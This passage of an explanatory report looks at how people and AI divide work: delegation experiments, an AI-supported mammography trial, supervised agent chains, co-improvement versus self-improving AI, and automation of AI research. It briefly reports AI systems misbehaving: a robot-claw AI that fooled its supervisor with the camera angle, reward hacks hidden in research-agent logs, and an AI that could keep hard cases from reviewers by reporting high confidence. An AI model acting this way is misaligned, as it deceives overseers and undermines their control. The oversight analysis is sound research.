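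Auditors would do better to look for hard cases than for errors. A sound AI keeps no hard cases, while a sample of 45 cases kept by the faulty one should contain about five. This only works if people can recognise hard cases, and there is evidence that they often can't.

### People are poor judges of what to hand over

Fügener, Grahl and colleagues (2022), in *Cognitive Challenges in Human–Artificial Intelligence Collaboration*, compared people who hand tasks to an AI with an AI that hands tasks to people. The task was to choose the right label for each of 100 photographs from ten options. Some people worked alone, and others could pass any photo to an image classifier whose accuracy they knew. When the classifier delegated, it gave a person every photo where it estimated that its best answer had less than a 71.7 percent chance of being right, which was the average accuracy of people working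 alone.

| Arrangement | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| People alone | 71.7% |
| People who could delegate to the AI | 74.0% |
| AI alone | 77.0% |
| AI that delegated to people | 87.0% |

People gained little from being able to delegate, and the gain was not statistically significant. They would have done better by handing every photo to the AI. The AI gained ten percentage points by delegating, and only 3 of the 146 human-AI pairs scored below the AI alone. Fügener and colleagues calculate that perfect delegation would have reached 89.9 percent, so a very simple rule achieved about three quarters of the possible gain.

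However, the researchers simulated the AI's delegation. The people in that group labelled all 100 photos, and the researchers then counted only their answers on the photos that the AI would have sent them. People who received only difficult photos might have tired faster or taken more care.

Reluctance to use AI doesn't explain why people delegated badly. In a second experiment with 453 people, the researchers advised one group to label a photo only if they were certain and otherwise pass it to the AI. For another group, the software applied this rule automatically, based on how certain each person said they were. The share of photos that went to the AI rose from 13 percent to about 34 percent in both groups. But accuracy rose only from 74.8 percent to 76.7 percent with the advice and 77.5 percent with the automatic rule, roughly what the AI scored alone.

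People's certainty rose with their accuracy on the easier photos. On photos that fewer than 70 percent of people got right, certainty had almost no relation to accuracy, so people delegated these photos more or less at random. Fügener and colleagues say people lacked "metaknowledge", the ability to know what you know. In a later experiment, showing people the right answer after every photo didn't improve their delegation.

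The AI had much better metaknowledge, at least on average. Its probabilities implied that it would get 76.9 photos right, and it got 77. This may not hold for every model or kind of case, but it held in one fairly severe test, in which the researchers lowered the resolution of the photos. The AI's accuracy fell to 54 percent, but delegating to people who scored 48 percent still raised accuracy by nine points.

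Fügener and colleagues acknowledge that people lose some control when the AI delegates. In their experiment the loss was small, because people had chosen the threshold and the AI only compared a number with it. The result supports letting an AI sort cases under a rule people have set, but it is much weaker evidence for letting an AI choose the rule.

### The Swedish mammography trial

A medical trial tested a related division of work in Swedish breast screening, where two radiologists normally read every scan. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to either this standard procedure or screening with AI support. Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025) reported the cancers detected and the workload in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening*. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) reported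 the main result, the number of cancers that appeared between screenings, in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading*.

In the AI group, a program gave each scan a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the scans with scores of 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10. The radiologists could see the scores. For scores of 8 and above, the program also marked suspicious areas, which radiologists looked at after reading the scan without the marks. Only radiologists decided whether to call a woman back for more tests, and they could take difficult cases to a meeting of two colleagues. The program also flagged the most suspicious scans, roughly 1 percent of the total, and radiologists were instructed to recall the women with these scans unless the finding was an obvious false alarm.

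| | AI-supported | Two radiologists, no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Cancers found between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers caught at screening (sensitivity) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer whom radiologists cleared (specificity) | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Women called back | 1,110 | 1,027 |
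| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

Screening with AI found 29 percent more cancers per woman screened, with 44 percent fewer readings and the same rate of false alarms. Some cancers would never have harmed the patient, so finding more is not always better. Cancers that appear between screenings are a better test, because they include those that radiologists missed. The AI group had 12 percent fewer of these, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.41). The researchers aimed to show only that AI support was no more than 20 percent worse on this measure. AI support narrowly met that standard, since the results are compatible with anything from 35 percent fewer such cancers to 18 percent more.

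In *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, an interim analysis of the first 80,000 women, Lång, Josefsson and colleagues report that the program gave a score of 10 to only 7 percent of scans in the AI group, but those scans contained 208 of the 244 cancers. The radiologists also used their authority to reject more than 60 percent of the program's strongest warnings, despite their instructions. Of the 490 women whose scans had the extra flag, they called back 189, of whom 136 had cancer. Some of the rejections may have been mistakes.

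The AI decided only how much attention radiologists gave each scan, so people still made the decisions and kept most of the benefit. If it gave a low score to a scan that showed cancer, a radiologist still read the scan, but the patient lost the second reader. In the worked example, a sorting mistake removed the human altogether.

This safeguard took a lot of work. Radiologists found six cancers among the 30,464 scans with scores of 1 to 7, or about one in 5,000. Lång and colleagues assume a reading speed of 50 scans an hour, which works out to about 100 hours of reading for each cancer. These scans also accounted for about two thirds of the readings in the AI group. If the AI had cleared them alone, it would have saved most of the remaining work and missed at most six of the 244 cancers. A health service might still choose to pay for those readings, partly because they would help staff notice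 if the AI started giving low scores to cancers.

The trial had no group in which the AI decided alone, so it can't show how much benefit was lost to human control. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* describes another trial, ScreenTrustCAD, in which an AI alone found about as many cancers as two radiologists (a ratio of 0.98). The ratio for AI support in the first trial was much higher, at 1.29, which suggests that the radiologists added something. But the comparison is weak, and the review advises against pooling these trials because they were designed to answer different questions.

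Screening is also a setting where people can keep control unusually easily. For each scan, a radiologist can answer a single yes-or-no question in about a minute. Biopsies and the cancer registry eventually show who was right. Of the 16 radiologists, 14 had more than five years' experience. A research lab has few of these advantages when an agent runs 300 experiments and decides which results a person should review.

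### Agents that assign work to other agents

In many agent systems, such as the one Anthropic built for research, a lead agent assigns work to other AIs and combines what they return. The human may see only her request and the final report. If the lead agent creates ten agents and each takes 100 actions, a log may record all 1,000, but someone who reads only the report relies on the lead agent to mention the ones that mattered.

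Instructions can also lose detail as they pass from one agent to the next. If each hand-off has a 95 percent chance of preserving a restriction, such as not touching customer data, the restriction has only about an 86 percent chance of surviving three hand-offs. Software that blocks access to the data is safer because it doesn't depend on any agent passing the restriction on.

In *Automating Supervision of AI Delegates*, the technology investor Jaan Tallinn and the AI researcher Richard Ngo contrast two kinds of AI that could do work like this. A fully autonomous AI acquires goals in training and keeps pursuing them, whether or not people have control or a veto. A supervised delegate can also make decisions without approval for each step, but it has no lasting goals beyond the tasks people give it. It tries to do only what its principal (the person it acts for) intends, and it doesn't take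 an action she has forbidden. It may still refuse an order, such as an illegal one.

Supervised delegation deliberately gives up some benefits. A delegate wouldn't do useful work outside its task or stop its user from making a series of bad choices. Tallinn and Ngo accept this because a clear boundary helps prevent a gradual slide into full autonomy.

It may be hard to tell which kind of AI a developer has built. Tallinn and Ngo imagine training an AI to follow instructions in a virtual world full of traps. The AI learns to avoid the traps because it can't finish its task if it gets caught. But an AI that values survival only as a means to finish the task earns nearly the same reward as one that values survival for its own sake, so training could produce either. Developers could make the second kind less likely by sometimes ordering the AI into a trap and rewarding it for obeying. But they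 would have to anticipate every unwanted goal like this, and Tallinn and Ngo doubt that they can for a general-purpose AI.

Chains of agents make this harder. An AI is always aligned with someone in particular, and an agent lower in the chain could be aligned with the human or with the lead agent. If the lead agent has misunderstood the human's request, an agent that faithfully serves the lead agent will act on the same misunderstanding. The lower agent should therefore treat the human as its principal, and its task should be no broader than the one the human gave the lead agent.

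Tallinn and Ngo hope AIs can help supervise other AIs, for instance by arguing opposite sides of a question before a human judge, but they regard such methods as speculative. They also describe an experiment in which an AI misled its human supervisor. The person rewarded the AI for grasping a ball with a robotic claw, and the AI learned to move the claw between the ball and the camera so that it only appeared to grasp the ball.

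### Who chooses what people review

That trick worked because the person saw only what the camera showed. An AI that assigns work has a similar influence over its reviewers because it selects the cases they see. It can keep a case from them unintentionally through overconfidence, as in the worked example, or deliberately, just by reporting high confidence. A system that gets feedback only on reviewed cases, as in *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, would also not be corrected on the hard cases it wrongly kept.

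Afroogh, Varshney and D'Cruz (2025), in *A Task-Driven Human-AI Collaboration*, distinguish between starting a task, controlling how it is done, and having the right to make the final decision. They cite research in which people typically preferred to let an AI start unfamiliar tasks while they kept control and the final decision. This arrangement seems good for keeping people in the lead, provided they also have a way to call up cases themselves, since they can't control or decide a case that never reaches them.

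A threshold that people set can do this, and its strength depends on what it measures. In the trial, people set the threshold at a score of 10, but the AI calculated the scores. An update to the AI can change what a score of 10 means, even if the threshold stays the same. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading of mammograms* compared the trial's version of the program with a newer one. The older version gave its top score to 87.1 percent of the cancers found at screening, and the newer one gave it to 93.5 percent. This is an improvement, but a hospital that installed the update would also change which women get a second reader. People therefore need to recheck such a threshold after every update.

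Thresholds are stronger when they are based on facts that the AI doesn't supply. A company can require a human decision on every payment above a certain sum, or on every irreversible deletion, however confident the AI is. Afroogh and colleagues recommend human oversight of all high-risk tasks, even simple ones. Ordinary software, rather than the AI, should apply these rules and draw the random audit samples.

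Such rules are blunt and can send people cases that the AI should keep. Suppose a rule sends people all 200 hard cases in the worked example, along with 100 easy ones. The total is then 44 errors, compared with 36 when the AI sorts perfectly and 51 when it keeps half of the hard cases. If all errors are equally bad, the rule reduces them on average only if the chance that the AI is keeping half of the hard cases is above 8/15, or about 53 percent. For routine work, it is probably better to let the AI sort and to audit what it keeps, and to save fixed rules for the rare decisions that could go very badly.

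## How people and an AI can improve the AI together

When an AI helps build other AI systems, its mistakes can end up in those systems, such as an adviser or a program that sorts cases. People were planning how to share this work with AI long before any AI could do it.

### Better tools for building tools

In *Augmenting Human Intellect* (1962), Douglas Engelbart wanted to make people better able to approach, understand and solve complex problems. He planned to start with the people who build the tools. In his summary from a 1968 demonstration (reproduced by the Doug Engelbart Institute), he called this "bootstrapping", meaning that the team developing an experimental system also uses it for its own work. Each improvement then helps the team make the next one, so this is already a self-improving loop, but it needs people to do the work.

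In 2019 the engineer Eric Drexler described a loop that needs people much less, in which many separate services automate AI development and no single agent rewrites itself. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) similarly says that AI agents, people, automated tests and computers can together form a self-improving arrangement, as long as the improvements from one cycle add to the capacity for further improvement. Removing the self-improving agent doesn't by itself keep people in charge, because the services could pass results straight to one another without anyone's approval.

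Supporters of "cyborgism", a proposal from the time of GPT-3, wanted people to do all the steering. They would build tools for thinking with a model that has no goals of its own, rather than agents to replace researchers. Their main example was Loom, an interface that shows many continuations of a text as branches of a tree. The researcher prunes some branches and extends others, so she directs the text without writing most of it. The supporters admitted that their evidence was mostly anecdotal and warned that it would be tempting to record the researcher's choices and automate them.

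### Co-improvement

Meta researchers Weston and Foerster (2025) propose co-improvement for today's agents in *AI & Human Co-Improvement for Safer Co-Superintelligence*. They define it as a collaboration in which people build the first system and then work with it on further improvements, so that each side makes the other more capable. They contrast this with self-improving AI, which aims to remove people from the loop as soon as possible.

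Weston and Foerster argue that current models are useful research partners mostly as a by-product of general progress. They want AI companies to train models directly for collaboration, as the companies did for coding, by measuring how well an AI works with researchers and then creating training data to improve it.

Weston's group has since tried this in *Aligning Autoresearch* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026), which trained two models on coding tasks with simulated users who clarified their requests, changed requirements and reported bugs. The larger model's success rate on problems spread over a conversation rose from 37.2 to 50.6 percent. Its average across these and ordinary one-message problems rose from 49.1 to 55.7 percent. If that average weights the two kinds equally, its score on ordinary problems stayed at about 61 percent, so it improved only at working with users. The smaller model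 improved on both kinds of problem. These results are encouraging for co-improvement, although taking a user's corrections on code is much easier than helping a user choose a research question.

### The research cycle, stage by stage

Weston and Foerster list the stages of research at which people and AI should work together. They describe nearly everything as joint and don't say who decides when the two disagree, so co-improvement is not automatically human-led. A human-led version would divide the main stages roughly like this:

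| Stage | What the AI supplies | What people decide |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing a problem | Known failures, earlier work, possible directions | Which problem is worth the time |
| Building a benchmark | Tasks, grading code, trial runs | What to measure, and whether the test measures it |
| Finding a method | Many candidate designs and algorithms | Which ones to back |
| Designing and running experiments | Plans, code, results | What would count as an answer, and when to stop |
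| Analysing errors | A reading of every output, grouped failures | Which explanation to believe, and what to do next |

Several recent experiments show what happens when people leave one of these stages.

**Choosing a problem.** Du and Chung (2026), in *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, put six agents in a simulated research community called Station. They gave the agents the main question from each of three recent machine-learning papers, but withheld the findings and blocked web access. The agents recovered 62.7 percent of the findings on average, compared with 15.4 percent for a more conventional team of coding agents. On the task that gave the Station agents the most freedom to choose their direction, they recovered 41.9 percent.

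Without a score, the agents also spent much of their effort on work that human researchers would find uninteresting. Du and Chung were especially worried about the "streetlight effect", in which agents move to easier questions and then justify them as important. They added regular self-assessments and an AI supervisor that held agents to their chosen directions. On one task, recovery was 75.8 percent with both additions and 57.9 percent without them. So software can provide some of the persistence that a good research director does. But people had still chosen the questions, and because the agents' findings were compared with a published paper, the agents got no credit for noticing something its authors missed.

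**Building a benchmark.** Li and colleagues had an agent build tests for other research agents, try models on them and revise them over ten rounds, aiming to make them hard but fair. When the agent worked without human direction, its best test was so easy that Claude Opus 5 scored 98 out of 100. In another case, a person asked for a test of whether authors' replies resolve reviewers' criticisms. Claude scored 83.1 on the test the agent built from one sentence of direction, and 65.9 on the test it built from a detailed specification and a chosen set of sources.

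It's unclear how much of this came from human judgment about what to measure, because the detailed directions and the sources arrived together. There was also only one run without direction, and the same model, Muse Spark, built the tests, attempted them and judged their quality. The result still suggests that a lab that leaves people out of this stage may end up with tests that its models can already pass.

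**Finding a method.** People are easiest to replace at this step, provided that a score can distinguish good methods from bad ones. Without such a score, agents may search too narrowly. In a case study on retrieving telecom support tickets, *Autonomous Research for Open-Ended Problems* (2026) found that agents preferred small local improvements to changes in the overall design. They also often needed "babysitting" to keep running. The study covered one task and three models, so these weaknesses may not be general. *AI for Auto-Research* (Kong, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a survey of AI across the research cycle, reports a related problem in which ideas from AI can look promising but weaken after implementation.

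**Designing and running experiments.** *AutoResearchClaw* (Liu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) describes a 23-stage system that takes a research idea and produces a paper. In one run without human input, the system compared eight ways of testing a model on small datasets and got identical results for all eight, but wrote the paper anyway. The software that checks for invented numbers didn't flag the problem, because the numbers were real. In another run, the human guidance included checking whether the methods gave different results at all, and the system produced a usable comparison. Noticing this kind of problem takes little expertise, but someone has to check whether the experiment can answer its question.

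Human advice can also help when agents get stuck. One of Li and colleagues' benchmark runs stalled after five rounds, with Muse Spark still scoring above 92. They continued the run in two copies, giving one copy three instructions, such as making the tasks take several hours, and the other none. Muse Spark scored 64.2 on the best test from the copy with instructions and 88.1 on the best test from the other.

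**Analysing errors.** An AI can read far more output than a person can, but it misses a lot. Li and colleagues collected 169 records of research runs that contained reward hacking, meaning that the agent raised its score without doing the intended task. A typical record had 264 commands, one of them a hack. Claude Opus 5, the best of eight models at locating the hacks, found about 73 percent of them on average, and roughly 30 percent of the commands it flagged were not hacks. An AI had planted the hacks in 128 of the records, so natural ones may be easier or harder to find. Nobody tested people on the same records, but a lab that left this stage entirely to AI would probably miss many hacks and could then train its next model to repeat them.

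### What may change without a person

Weston and Foerster also sort forms of self-improvement by which parts of a system can change without a person's involvement. The parts are the weights (the numbers a model learns), the training data, the objective (what training rewards), the architecture and the code.

| Form of self-improvement | Changes without a person | Still fixed by people |
|---|---|---|
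| Ordinary training | Weights | Data, objective, architecture, code |
| Training on its own outputs, or on tasks it sets itself | Weights, data | Objective, architecture, code |
| Judging its own work | Weights, data, objective | Architecture, code |
| Rewriting its own algorithm or architecture | Weights, objective, architecture, code | Data |
| Recursive self-improvement | All five | Nothing |

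Leading companies already use several of these forms. Weston and Foerster describe AI-written training data and AI judges as standard, but regard full recursive self-improvement as theoretical. *Continually Self-Improving AI*, Yang's Stanford thesis (2026), treats the remaining human contributions as limits to overcome. Yang has models generate their own training data and search for learning algorithms beyond those researchers could explore by hand. Weston and Foerster think those human contributions also give people opportunities to steer the AI's development.

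The objective is probably the most important part for people to control, because it determines what counts as an improvement. An AI can design a new architecture while people choose the test it has to do well on, but if the AI also rewrites the test, it can report progress in a direction nobody wanted.

But the classification leaves out who decides whether to use the new system. A company could let an AI change all five parts and still have people test each successor before it replaces the old one. Another company could do only ordinary training and release the result without testing it. People at the first company may have more control, even though it automates much more of the work.

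### A pipeline with fixed decision points

One practical way to keep people in charge is to make an automated pipeline stop at set points for a person to decide what happens next. *HLER* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) describes software that does this for economics research. The software examines a dataset, proposes research questions, runs the statistics, writes a paper and reviews it. A person chooses the question near the start and decides at the end whether the paper is good enough to publish.

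Of 14 runs, 12 produced a complete paper with no other human help. A run took 20 to 25 minutes and cost between $0.80 and $1.50. When the model had seen a profile of the dataset, 87 percent of its proposed questions were feasible, compared with 41 percent when it knew only the dataset's name and a general topic. No person had yet selected any of these questions, so the gain came from the data profile. The papers' average score rose from 4.8 to 6.3 out of 10 over several revisions, but the model that wrote the papers also scored them. Its scores for novelty barely changed (from 5.2 to 5.5).

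Zhu and Wang show that a pipeline with human decision points can work, but not that the people improve it, because they didn't compare it with a pipeline that had none. Their main example also suggests that two human decision points may be too few. The researcher chose to ask whether education reduces the occupational gender gap among rural women in China. The software then compared people with themselves at different dates. Few adults gain much education after they start work, so this comparison provides little evidence about the effect of education. The automated reviewer flagged concerns about the design, but no person had to approve it before the analysis ran. The researcher can reject the paper and run the pipeline again for a dollar, but a badly designed training run in AI research can cost much more.

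Liu and colleagues compared different decision points by running their system on ten topics under seven arrangements. They counted a paper as accepted if it scored at least 5 out of 10.

| Human input | Valid papers | Accepted papers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8 | 2 |
| Three checkpoints, from literature to final quality | 10 | 5 |
| Three points before the experiments | 8 | 3 |
| Three points after the experiments | 6 | 3 |
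| Six chosen points, before and after | 8 | 7 |
| The end of every phase | 7 | 3 |
| All 23 steps | 10 | 5 |

The researchers conclude that advice at a few well-chosen points is better than no advice or constant approval. The acceptance rates were 87.5, 25 and 50 percent respectively, excluding topics without a valid paper. Advice before the experiments made the plans feasible, in one case by cutting a design from 240 combinations of conditions to 60. Advice afterwards kept the claims in line with the results, but it couldn't supply evidence the experiments hadn't produced.

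The advantage over no advice is large, but the difference between seven papers and five could easily be chance. The human input was also scripted, and most of what the system received in the last arrangement was simple approval. The experiment can't show whether a real researcher who read all 23 steps would have caught more problems or become tired and approved everything.

### Setting the problem and leaving the method to agents

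People can also do most of their work before the research begins. In *EurekAgent* (Xin, Siow and colleagues, 2026), people write the problem description and a scoring program, and set limits on time and money. Agents then choose their own methods. In each round, one agent session proposes up to three approaches, separate sessions develop them in parallel, and software ranks the results for the next round. A person can watch and send messages but doesn't have to.

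Much of the control comes from restricting what agents can do, in ways that don't depend on their cooperation. Agents can submit a solution for scoring, but they can't read or change the scoring program. Each run takes place in an isolated container, so it can't damage files elsewhere. Parallel sessions can't see each other's work until the next round, which makes them less likely to converge on one idea too early.

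On a task to speed up a matrix calculation, the agents' best program took 2,005 microseconds, compared with 2,096 for the best human entry. The agents also reached medal level in six of seven machine-learning competitions. For less than $11, they set a record for packing 26 circles into a square so that the sum of the radii is as large as possible.

The circle record also shows how much depends on the scoring program. The agents reached 2.635999, beating the previous best AI result by 0.000013. But the program allowed circles to overlap by up to a millionth. Enlarging all 26 radii by half a millionth in a packing where the circles only touch would add exactly 0.000013 without improving the arrangement. The earlier result had the same tolerance, so the comparison was fair. The agents may have found a better arrangement, but we can't tell from the score. Anthropic's experiment on weak supervisors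 had a similar problem, because its high score didn't fully carry over to production models.

HLER and EurekAgent are human-led, but neither is full co-improvement, because people are absent from most stages. Both work best when the person knows in advance where her judgment will matter, or can express that judgment as a score.

### Is co-improvement faster?

Weston and Foerster claim that co-improvement is the fastest way to superintelligence. They reason that researchers hit many dead ends before finding major advances in AI, and that people and AI currently have different strengths.

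When a problem has a reliable score, the evidence is mostly against human involvement. Anthropic's agents did far better than two human researchers, and EurekAgent set its records without people choosing the methods. The case for human involvement is stronger on open-ended problems, where Li and colleagues got harder tests with human direction and Liu and colleagues got more acceptable papers. But neither team measured whether human help saved time.

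Simple arithmetic shows what would have to be true. Suppose an AI takes T hours per attempt and produces a usable result with probability p. With h hours of human help, the probability rises to q. If attempts run one after another until one succeeds, the average time is T/p without help and (T + h)/q with it. Help makes the research faster when

h < T·(q/p − 1)

If we take Liu and colleagues' acceptance rates as a rough guide, p is 0.2 and q is 0.7. For an attempt that takes ten hours, human help is worth up to 25 hours. If better models raised p to 0.6 and q stayed the same, help would be worth only one hour and 40 minutes. A lab that can run many attempts at once has even less reason to wait for a person. But the formula assumes that someone can recognise a usable result without time or effort, and recognising one is often the hard part of open-ended research.

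*PaperClaw* (2026) gives slight evidence that the advantage may shrink. A paper written with continuous human feedback and one written without it both scored 7 out of 10, although they covered different topics. Another autonomous attempt stopped after a feasibility check and scored 3. Human help seemed to matter mainly when the AI would otherwise have failed, and those cases should become rarer. Li and colleagues also expect their results to change as models improve. So co-improvement may well be faster today for research that nobody knows how to score, but that is only weak evidence that it will stay faster.

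### Is it safer?

The safety argument is more durable because it doesn't require people to be better researchers than the AI. Weston and Foerster say that people who take part at every stage have more chances to notice a bad direction and change it. A fully autonomous system might pursue a badly specified goal with nobody in a position to object. Kong and colleagues give this some support in their survey, concluding that more automation can hide failures instead of removing them, and that collaboration governed by people is the most reliable way to use AI in research.

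Even when people have the final say at every step, they may not be steering the work. Anthropic's study of data analysis found that they can still mostly choose what the agent favours. Co-improvement would bring the AI into even earlier decisions, including which problems to study. A researcher who picks from an AI's list of promising directions may never think of one it left out. She could reduce that risk by writing her own list first.

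Weston and Foerster also expect AI to help solve safety problems. For example, an AI with superhuman skill in machine-learning theory might help produce AI that is provably safe. People would still need to check that the theorem's definition of "safe" matches what they want, because the proof would hold only for that definition.

Another risk is that training an AI to collaborate also produces the data needed to replace its human collaborator. Supporters of cyborgism worried about this. Li and colleagues' simulated users, which were built from logs of real people correcting coding agents, are a mild example. The simulated users were meant to make models more responsive to people, but a company could use similar records of researchers' decisions to train an AI to make those decisions.

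The safety claim is plausible, but it rests on argument because no experiment has compared the safety of the two approaches. Researchers could test it by giving a co-improvement team and a mostly autonomous system the same projects, planting serious flaws in the agents' work and seeing which arrangement catches more of them.

### Where co-improvement leads

A deeper problem is that Weston and Foerster expect successful co-improvement to end in a superintelligent system that can improve itself, but also want people to remain a necessary part of all kinds of decision-making. Once a system can improve itself, people are no longer necessary for technical progress. People would stay involved only if those in charge chose to keep them involved, and co-improvement includes no rule requiring this.

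They can reply that human help at each step still matters because it gives people more chances to build safeguards and to learn how the system works before it can continue improving alone. This is a good reason to prefer co-improvement as a transition, but it doesn't show that people can stay in the lead afterwards.

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, reviewed the proposal in *Import AI 437* in December 2025. He called co-improvement a sensible goal that may be hard to achieve, and wondered whether its authors were "grasping for a world that is unlikely to exist". He doubts that companies will choose this path, since he thinks automated AI research is probably imminent, but he doesn't argue that co-improvement would fail if they did choose it.

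Jeff Clune defends the opposite choice in *Why I work on self-improving AI despite the risks*. He has a stake in the answer because he co-founded Recursive Superintelligence, which works on self-improving AI, but he also takes the risks seriously and has campaigned for AI safety. He gives three reasons. First, superintelligence could cure diseases and create abundance, and he thinks these benefits outweigh the risks. Second, he believes somebody will build self-improving AI anyway, so people who care about safety should be among those building it. Third, self-improving methods can make AI safer, for instance by automatically finding a model's weaknesses and helping to fix them.

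The first reason doesn't favour self-improvement over co-improvement, because Weston and Foerster hope for the same benefits from co-improvement. It would do so only if self-improvement were faster and the time saved were worth the added risk. Given how many people die of diseases that AI might cure, even a year's delay would do serious harm, but an irreversible mistake could do much more.

His second reason is stronger, but even if self-improving AI is inevitable, that doesn't determine when it will arrive. Another careful company could improve the outcome by setting a better example or developing safety methods that others adopt. It could also speed up the race and leave everyone less time. Clune doesn't show which effect would be larger. Weston and Foerster can accept that self-improving AI will arrive and still argue that people should work on it together with AI until then.

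They can accept most of his third reason too, since they also want AI to search for flaws in AI. They still disagree with him about whether a person has to agree that a flaw is fixed before the system starts building its successor.

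## How much AI research humans still lead, and what the AI adds

Much of the research at AI companies already resembles co-improvement, and in 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI published figures on how people and AI divide the work. People are doing a shrinking share of it, and the research is going faster. The size of the speedup is less certain, because most of the figures come from the companies themselves and AI models did some of the measuring.

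### Six levels of automation

Anthropic tracks how AI research is divided between humans and AI with its R&D Automation Index. The index uses the 0-to-5 scale from Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), and Anthropic calls the levels AL0 to AL5.

| Level | What the AI does | What people do | Share of Anthropic's AI research, August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL0: not used | Nothing | Everything | Under 10% for AL0 to AL2 together |
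| AL1: marginal | Helps with an occasional lookup or some polishing | Work as they did before | |
| AL2: assists | Speeds up parts of the task | Do most of the steering and review everything | |
| AL3: collaborates | Does large chunks under close direction | Make the decisions and join the pieces together | About 64% or more |
| AL4: leads | Completes most of the task from a high-level request | Supervise, correct the course and approve the output | About 26% |
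| AL5: autonomous | Does the task from end to end | Little or nothing | None |

In February, Claude led less than 1 percent of the work. Reuters' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* (2026) reports that Anthropic will publish its measures regularly, so outsiders should be able to follow the trend.

"Leads" is a confusing name for AL4 because a person still supervises the work and approves the result. A task at AL4 can therefore be human-led, as long as the approval is real. *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* (Wheatley, 2026) describes the move to "AI leads" as AI making more consequential decisions, such as which direction to take the research. That would be a much bigger change than Epoch AI's definition requires.

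The work may also have changed less suddenly than the rise from under 1 to 26 percent in six months suggests. Suppose a researcher used to ask Claude for four pieces of an evaluation and join them together herself, and now asks for the whole evaluation and checks it. That moves the task from AL3 to AL4. If many tasks were close to this boundary in February, one better model could have moved them all to AL4. But Claude could also take over much more of a task within AL3 without changing the 26 percent.

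According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, Anthropic sampled about 15,000 research tasks from July's work records, Slack messages and other documents. It sorted them into 542 categories, 378 of them at the finest level. Claude then studied how staff carried out each kind of task and how much AI took part, and a separate Claude model assigned the level of AI involvement. Claude therefore did most of the rating of its own role, and it may have overrated that role because logs record every command an agent ran but very little of the researcher's thinking. But human raters would also have had to guess, and Epoch AI calls its own ratings "quite subjective".

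An average over tasks also doesn't show which tasks matter most. If each of the 378 narrowest categories had equal weight, the decision whether to scale up a training method would count for about a quarter of one percent of the total, even though it can commit a company to months of computing. By this measure, Claude could lead 99 percent of the work while people still made every decision that shaped the next model, or lead only 26 percent and already have taken over some of those decisions.

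Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes an extrapolation by Benjamin Todd in which Claude leads Anthropic's internal research by mid-2027 and plausibly automates nearly all of it by the end of the year. This could happen, but the tasks that people keep longest may be the ones where AI improves most slowly. Epoch AI warns that a list based on today's human workflows would miss progress that AI makes in other ways.

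### Running an experiment and choosing one

Claude is already far better than people at improving a result when the goal and the test are fixed. Anthropic has each model it releases speed up code that trains a small AI, subject to the same correctness checks. In May 2025 Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast, and by April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast. The size of the gain depends on how much the starting code can be improved, so it doesn't predict the savings in real training runs. The comparisons between models and with the researcher are more informative.

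In Anthropic's experiment on weak supervisors, the agents had more freedom because they designed every test themselves. They recovered 97 percent in 800 hours, while the two researchers recovered 23 percent in a week. If each researcher worked 40 hours that week, the researchers recovered more per hour, at 0.29 percentage points against the agents' 0.12.

That comparison is somewhat unfair to the agents, since the last part of a gap is usually the hardest to close. An hour of an agent's work also cost only about $22.50 in computing, and ten agents working in parallel could complete 800 hours in less than four days. Much of the agents' advantage may have been how much of their work a company can buy. Nobody knows how much of the gap the two researchers would have recovered if they had also worked for 800 hours.

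Anthropic says the only meaningful role people played was setting the direction. That was still a large role, because few open problems come with a baseline, an upper limit and a way to score progress between them, and someone had to define this problem in those terms. The method didn't transfer cleanly to production-scale models, so the agents apparently did better on the problem as people had specified it than on the problem people cared about.

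### A test of research judgment

Anthropic has also tried to measure research judgment more directly. It examined real sessions from January to March 2026 in which its researchers worked with Claude on open-ended problems, such as why a training run kept crashing. In each session it found a moment when the researcher pursued a direction that temporarily took the work off course, for a total of 129 moments. Anthropic showed several Claude models the work up to that point and asked what they would do next. A separate Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, judged whether the model's suggestion was better than what the researcher had done.

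The judge preferred the suggestion from Claude Opus 4.5, the company's best model in November 2025, 51 percent of the time. It preferred the suggestion from Mythos Preview, in April 2026, 64 percent of the time.

This doesn't mean that Mythos Preview has better judgment than the researchers, because Anthropic deliberately picked moments when the researcher's choice had room for improvement. Suppose a researcher and a model each choose well 80 percent of the time, and their mistakes are independent. If someone collects only the moments when the researcher chose badly, the model will have chosen well in 80 percent of them and will look far better, even though the two are equally good.

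Anthropic acknowledges that this isn't a like-for-like comparison. It ran the same test on 127 other moments, when the researcher's next step was already strong, and there the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20 percent of the time. These numbers allow a rough estimate of how the model would do overall. If d is the share of moments that are detours, and the rest are like the 127, then

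share of moments when the model's suggestion is better = 0.64·d + 0.20·(1 − d)

This passes 50 percent only when d is above about 68 percent, which would mean that researchers take a wrong turn at about two of every three moments. That's hard to believe, even though research can go badly for weeks. So on this evidence, people still choose the next step better overall than the model does.

The judge also knew the result of the researcher's step but had to imagine the result of the model's suggestion. That probably helped the models when the researcher's step had failed and hurt them when it had succeeded.

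The improvement from 51 to 64 percent is more informative than either number alone, because both models were tested on the same moments, with the same bias. With only 129 moments, each figure has a margin of error of eight or nine points, so the size of the improvement is uncertain. The results do suggest that a researcher who has gone wrong could often get a better idea from the model, but she would need to know she had gone wrong. If she asked for a suggestion at every step and always took it, she would also give up many of her own good choices.

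### METR's estimate of the pace

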